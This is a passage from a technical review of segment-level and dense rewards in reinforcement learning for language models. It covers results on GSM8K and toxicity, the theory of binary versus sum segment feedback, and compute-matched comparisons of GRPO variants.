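Uninformative scores would explain why training didn't improve the model, but not why its answers were less than half as long as the starting model's. The answers may have become shorter because the rewards are summed. If the scores at segment ends were negative on average after normalization, each added segment would tend to lower the total, and PPO would learn to stop early. This is a guess, because Yin and colleagues don't report these scores or how they normalized them.

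They conclude that segment-level rewards need a segment-level reward model, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The hybrid may have failed because of how the model's outputs were converted into segment rewards, as well as because of the model itself. A whole-response model's output at the end of a segment is a score for all the text so far, so adding up the outputs counts the opening repeatedly. Difference rewards, as in RED, avoid this, and a run that used them would help show how much the conversion contributed to the failure.

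### An unexpected result in mathematics

Yin and colleagues also tested the Phi-3-mini policies on six standard benchmarks to check whether training had damaged other abilities. One of these, GSM8K, has a test set of 1,319 grade-school math problems. Software checks the final answers, so the score doesn't depend on answer length or a judge's preferences.

| Reward model | Rewards given to PPO | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
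| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before PPO) | None | 81.6 |
| Whole response | One per response | 77.8 |
| Segment | One per response | 78.6 |
| Whole response | One per segment | 81.0 |
| Sentence | One per sentence | 84.1 |
| Segment | One per segment | 86.7 |
| Token | One per token | 87.3 |

With the same segment reward model, training with one reward per segment scored 8.1 points higher than training with one reward per response. The standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. This comparison is arguably the cleanest evidence in the paper that the conversion matters, though Yin and colleagues don't discuss it.

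Segment and token rewards scored nearly the same, so this result doesn't favor segments over tokens. It also doesn't show that dense rewards made the model better overall. Compared with the starting model, the segment policy lost about two points on each of two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and Winogrande, and its average over all six benchmarks rose only from 70.79% to 70.98%. Dense rewards may have improved mathematical reasoning, or they may have preserved a habit of writing out steps that the single reward weakened.

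### Earlier tests of denser rewards

The 2023 toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues is a more direct test of density, because its dense and single rewards share an underlying goal. GPT-2 large continued prompts that often lead to toxic text. The score is the highest toxicity among four continuations, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

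| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Sentence rewards reduced toxicity by 0.111, compared with 0.062 for the single reward, and hardly affected fluency. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. The results are averages over three runs.

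Still, the same classifier provided the rewards and measured the outcome, and the two methods used different values of $\lambda$ and the KL coefficient. The outputs had at most 48 tokens, so each contained only a few sentences. With so few sentences, an effect this large would be surprising if it came only from reward density.

The question-answering experiment changed both the content and the density of the rewards. The baseline replaced the three specialized reward models with one model trained on overall preferences, which picked the better of two answers only 57.2% of the time. The completeness model was 70.9% accurate on its own pairwise task, and the relevance and factuality models classified 69.6% and 77.8% of their segments correctly. The baseline therefore learned from a much less accurate reward as well as a sparser one.

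Human evaluators compared answers to 200 questions. They preferred the model trained with dense rewards in 61 cases (30.5%) and the baseline in 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The result for completeness is stronger, with 39 wins against 19. But even the dense version rewarded completeness only once per answer, so this gain may come more from what the reward measured than from its density.

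Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, kept the reward model fixed and varied only how its score for a whole response was divided among the tokens. They tested nine variants, which used attention weights or estimates of each token's contribution, against a single reward at the end of the response. On a dialogue dataset, all nine had higher length-controlled win rates than the single reward, by 2.3 to 8.9 points. On UltraFeedback, only five did, and the differences ranged from −6.6 to +7.2 points. The benefit of dense rewards therefore depends on the dataset and on how the score is divided.

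### Theory of segment feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked how much a learner gains from more frequent feedback when it uses the feedback well. In their model, each attempt at a task has $H$ steps, divided into $m$ equal-length segments. Every step has an unknown reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, and the learner gets feedback only at the end of each segment. They measured performance by regret, the total reward lost over many attempts compared with always using the best policy.

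The answer depends on the kind of feedback. With binary feedback, the learner sees a thumbs up with probability $\sigma(x)$, where $x$ is the sum of the rewards in the segment. The regret then contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

and a lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this exponential dependence. For $H = 100$ and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, the factor is about 70 billion with one segment, 12 with ten segments and 1.3 with a hundred.

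This happens because the sigmoid function flattens out at large values. If one policy earns a total reward of 10 and another earns 9, their chances of a thumbs up for the whole attempt are 99.995% and 99.988%, almost impossible to tell apart. If the attempt is split into ten equal segments, the chances per segment are 73.1% and 71.1%, and the learner soon detects the difference.

With sum feedback, the learner instead receives the segment's total reward plus noise. The best achievable regret then barely depends on $m$. More segments provide more observations, but each covers less of the attempt. These two effects cancel when the learner estimates an attempt's total reward, which is all that matters for choosing a policy.

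Du and colleagues confirmed both patterns in small simulated tasks with 1 to 100 segments and 20 runs per setting. As the number of segments increased, regret fell steeply under binary feedback but only slightly under sum feedback.

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended the results to large state spaces and, for binary feedback, to segments of unequal length. Their bound for unequal segments includes the sum

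$$\sum_j \left(e^{n_j r_{\max}} + e^{-n_j r_{\max}} + 2\right),$$

where $n_j$ is the length of segment $j$. With $r_{\max} = 1$, the running example's segments of 2, 5 and 3 tokens give 182, while three segments of equal length would give 90. Long segments dominate the sum, so equal lengths give the best bound. This is a guarantee about the worst case, and it doesn't rule out a benefit from boundaries that follow the meaning of the text.

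A segment reward model gives PPO numerical scores to add up, which is closer to sum feedback, so the theory suggests that splitting a score more finely offers little fundamental advantage. But the theory applies to algorithms that estimate the reward of each kind of step and then plan with those estimates, and PPO does neither. PPO has to estimate from noisy samples how much each token contributed to the reward, so it can benefit from dense rewards even when an ideal learner would not.

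*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) argues that a single reward for the whole response is enough to estimate the token-level policy gradient without bias. Denser rewards could still help, because an unbiased estimate can be very noisy, and noise is the main problem that dense rewards should reduce.

The binary result may matter more for collecting human labels. Preference labels are binary and cover whole responses, so the theory gives some reason to expect that a reward model would learn much faster from thumbs-up labels on separate segments.

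### Dense rewards at equal compute

Comparing methods after the same number of updates ignores how many tokens and how much time each update takes. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) instead compared methods given equal numbers of generated tokens or equal training time, using 1,668 training runs of six small models on math problems.

The main dense reward divides each solution into six segments. At each of the five cuts, the model generates several continuations, and the share that reach the correct answer estimates the chance of success from that point. A segment's credit is the change in this estimate between the segment's start and end. This is called a Monte Carlo reward because it relies on random sampling.

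With four continuations per cut, the Monte Carlo reward gave accuracy 1.5 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, so the same token budget was enough for 50 updates instead of 584. The table shows accuracy relative to ordinary GRPO for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in percentage points.

| Dense reward | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
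| --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo, 4 continuations | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Monte Carlo, 2 continuations | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| Monte Carlo, 1 continuation | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in predicted value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, predicted value as baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

This argument about compute barely applies to a segment reward model, because it needs no continuations. One pass over the finished response gives the scores at all segment ends, and a whole-response reward model needs the same pass to produce its single score. The entropy rule needs the supervised model's predictions at every token, but PPO already runs that model as the reference model for the KL penalty. The remaining computation is minor. Longer answers take more compute to generate, but on AlpacaEval the segment policies' answers were only 2% to 16% longer than the whole-response policies'.

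The learned critic's results are more relevant because it also generates no extra tokens. It predicts success from the policy's internal activations, and it roughly tied with ordinary GRPO at equal tokens. Dense credit that takes little compute can therefore bring almost no gain. The comparison with segment rewards isn't exact, because a math checker already provides a reliable reward for the whole answer, whereas a segment reward model changes what the policy is trained to maximize.

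Tuning alone can also produce gains of a few points. Singh and colleagues found that doubling the learning rate for ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on Qwen3-0.6B by 1.9 points, about as much as the best method they tested. Yin and colleagues left $\beta$ and most other settings at their defaults, so some of their smaller gaps could come from settings that happened to suit one kind of reward.

### Replication and reuse since 2025

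Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the full method, although the code and trained models are public. One of the released models, *meta-llama-3.1-instruct-8b-bandit-rm-700k* on Hugging Face, is a whole-response reward model for a starting model that doesn't appear in the paper's results.

Related work also uses segments but derives their credit differently. *Segment Policy Optimization*, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, estimates credit for segments as a compromise between PPO's token-level estimates and GRPO's single value per response. One version also trains on the continuations it samples. Singh and colleagues' adaptation of this reuse scored 5.2 points below ordinary GRPO at equal training time. *HISR* (2026) uses segment-level rewards for agents that act over several turns. Neither paper tests converting learned preference scores into token rewards.

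The original experiments also used models that are now weak for their size. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which is about as large as Phi-3-mini but scored 59.39% on length-controlled AlpacaEval before this training. Training on UltraFeedback prompts with an ordinary reward model raised the score to 77.05% with GRPO and 80.90% with the paper's own method. The best segment-trained model in Yin and colleagues' tables reached 31.05%.

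In the same experiment, the learned reward kept rising between steps 150 and 450, but later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval. Yin and colleagues compare their runs after a fixed number of passes over the prompts, so a method that peaks early could look worse than it is. A replication on a current model would need to score checkpoints from several points in training and use more than one seed for each kind of reward.
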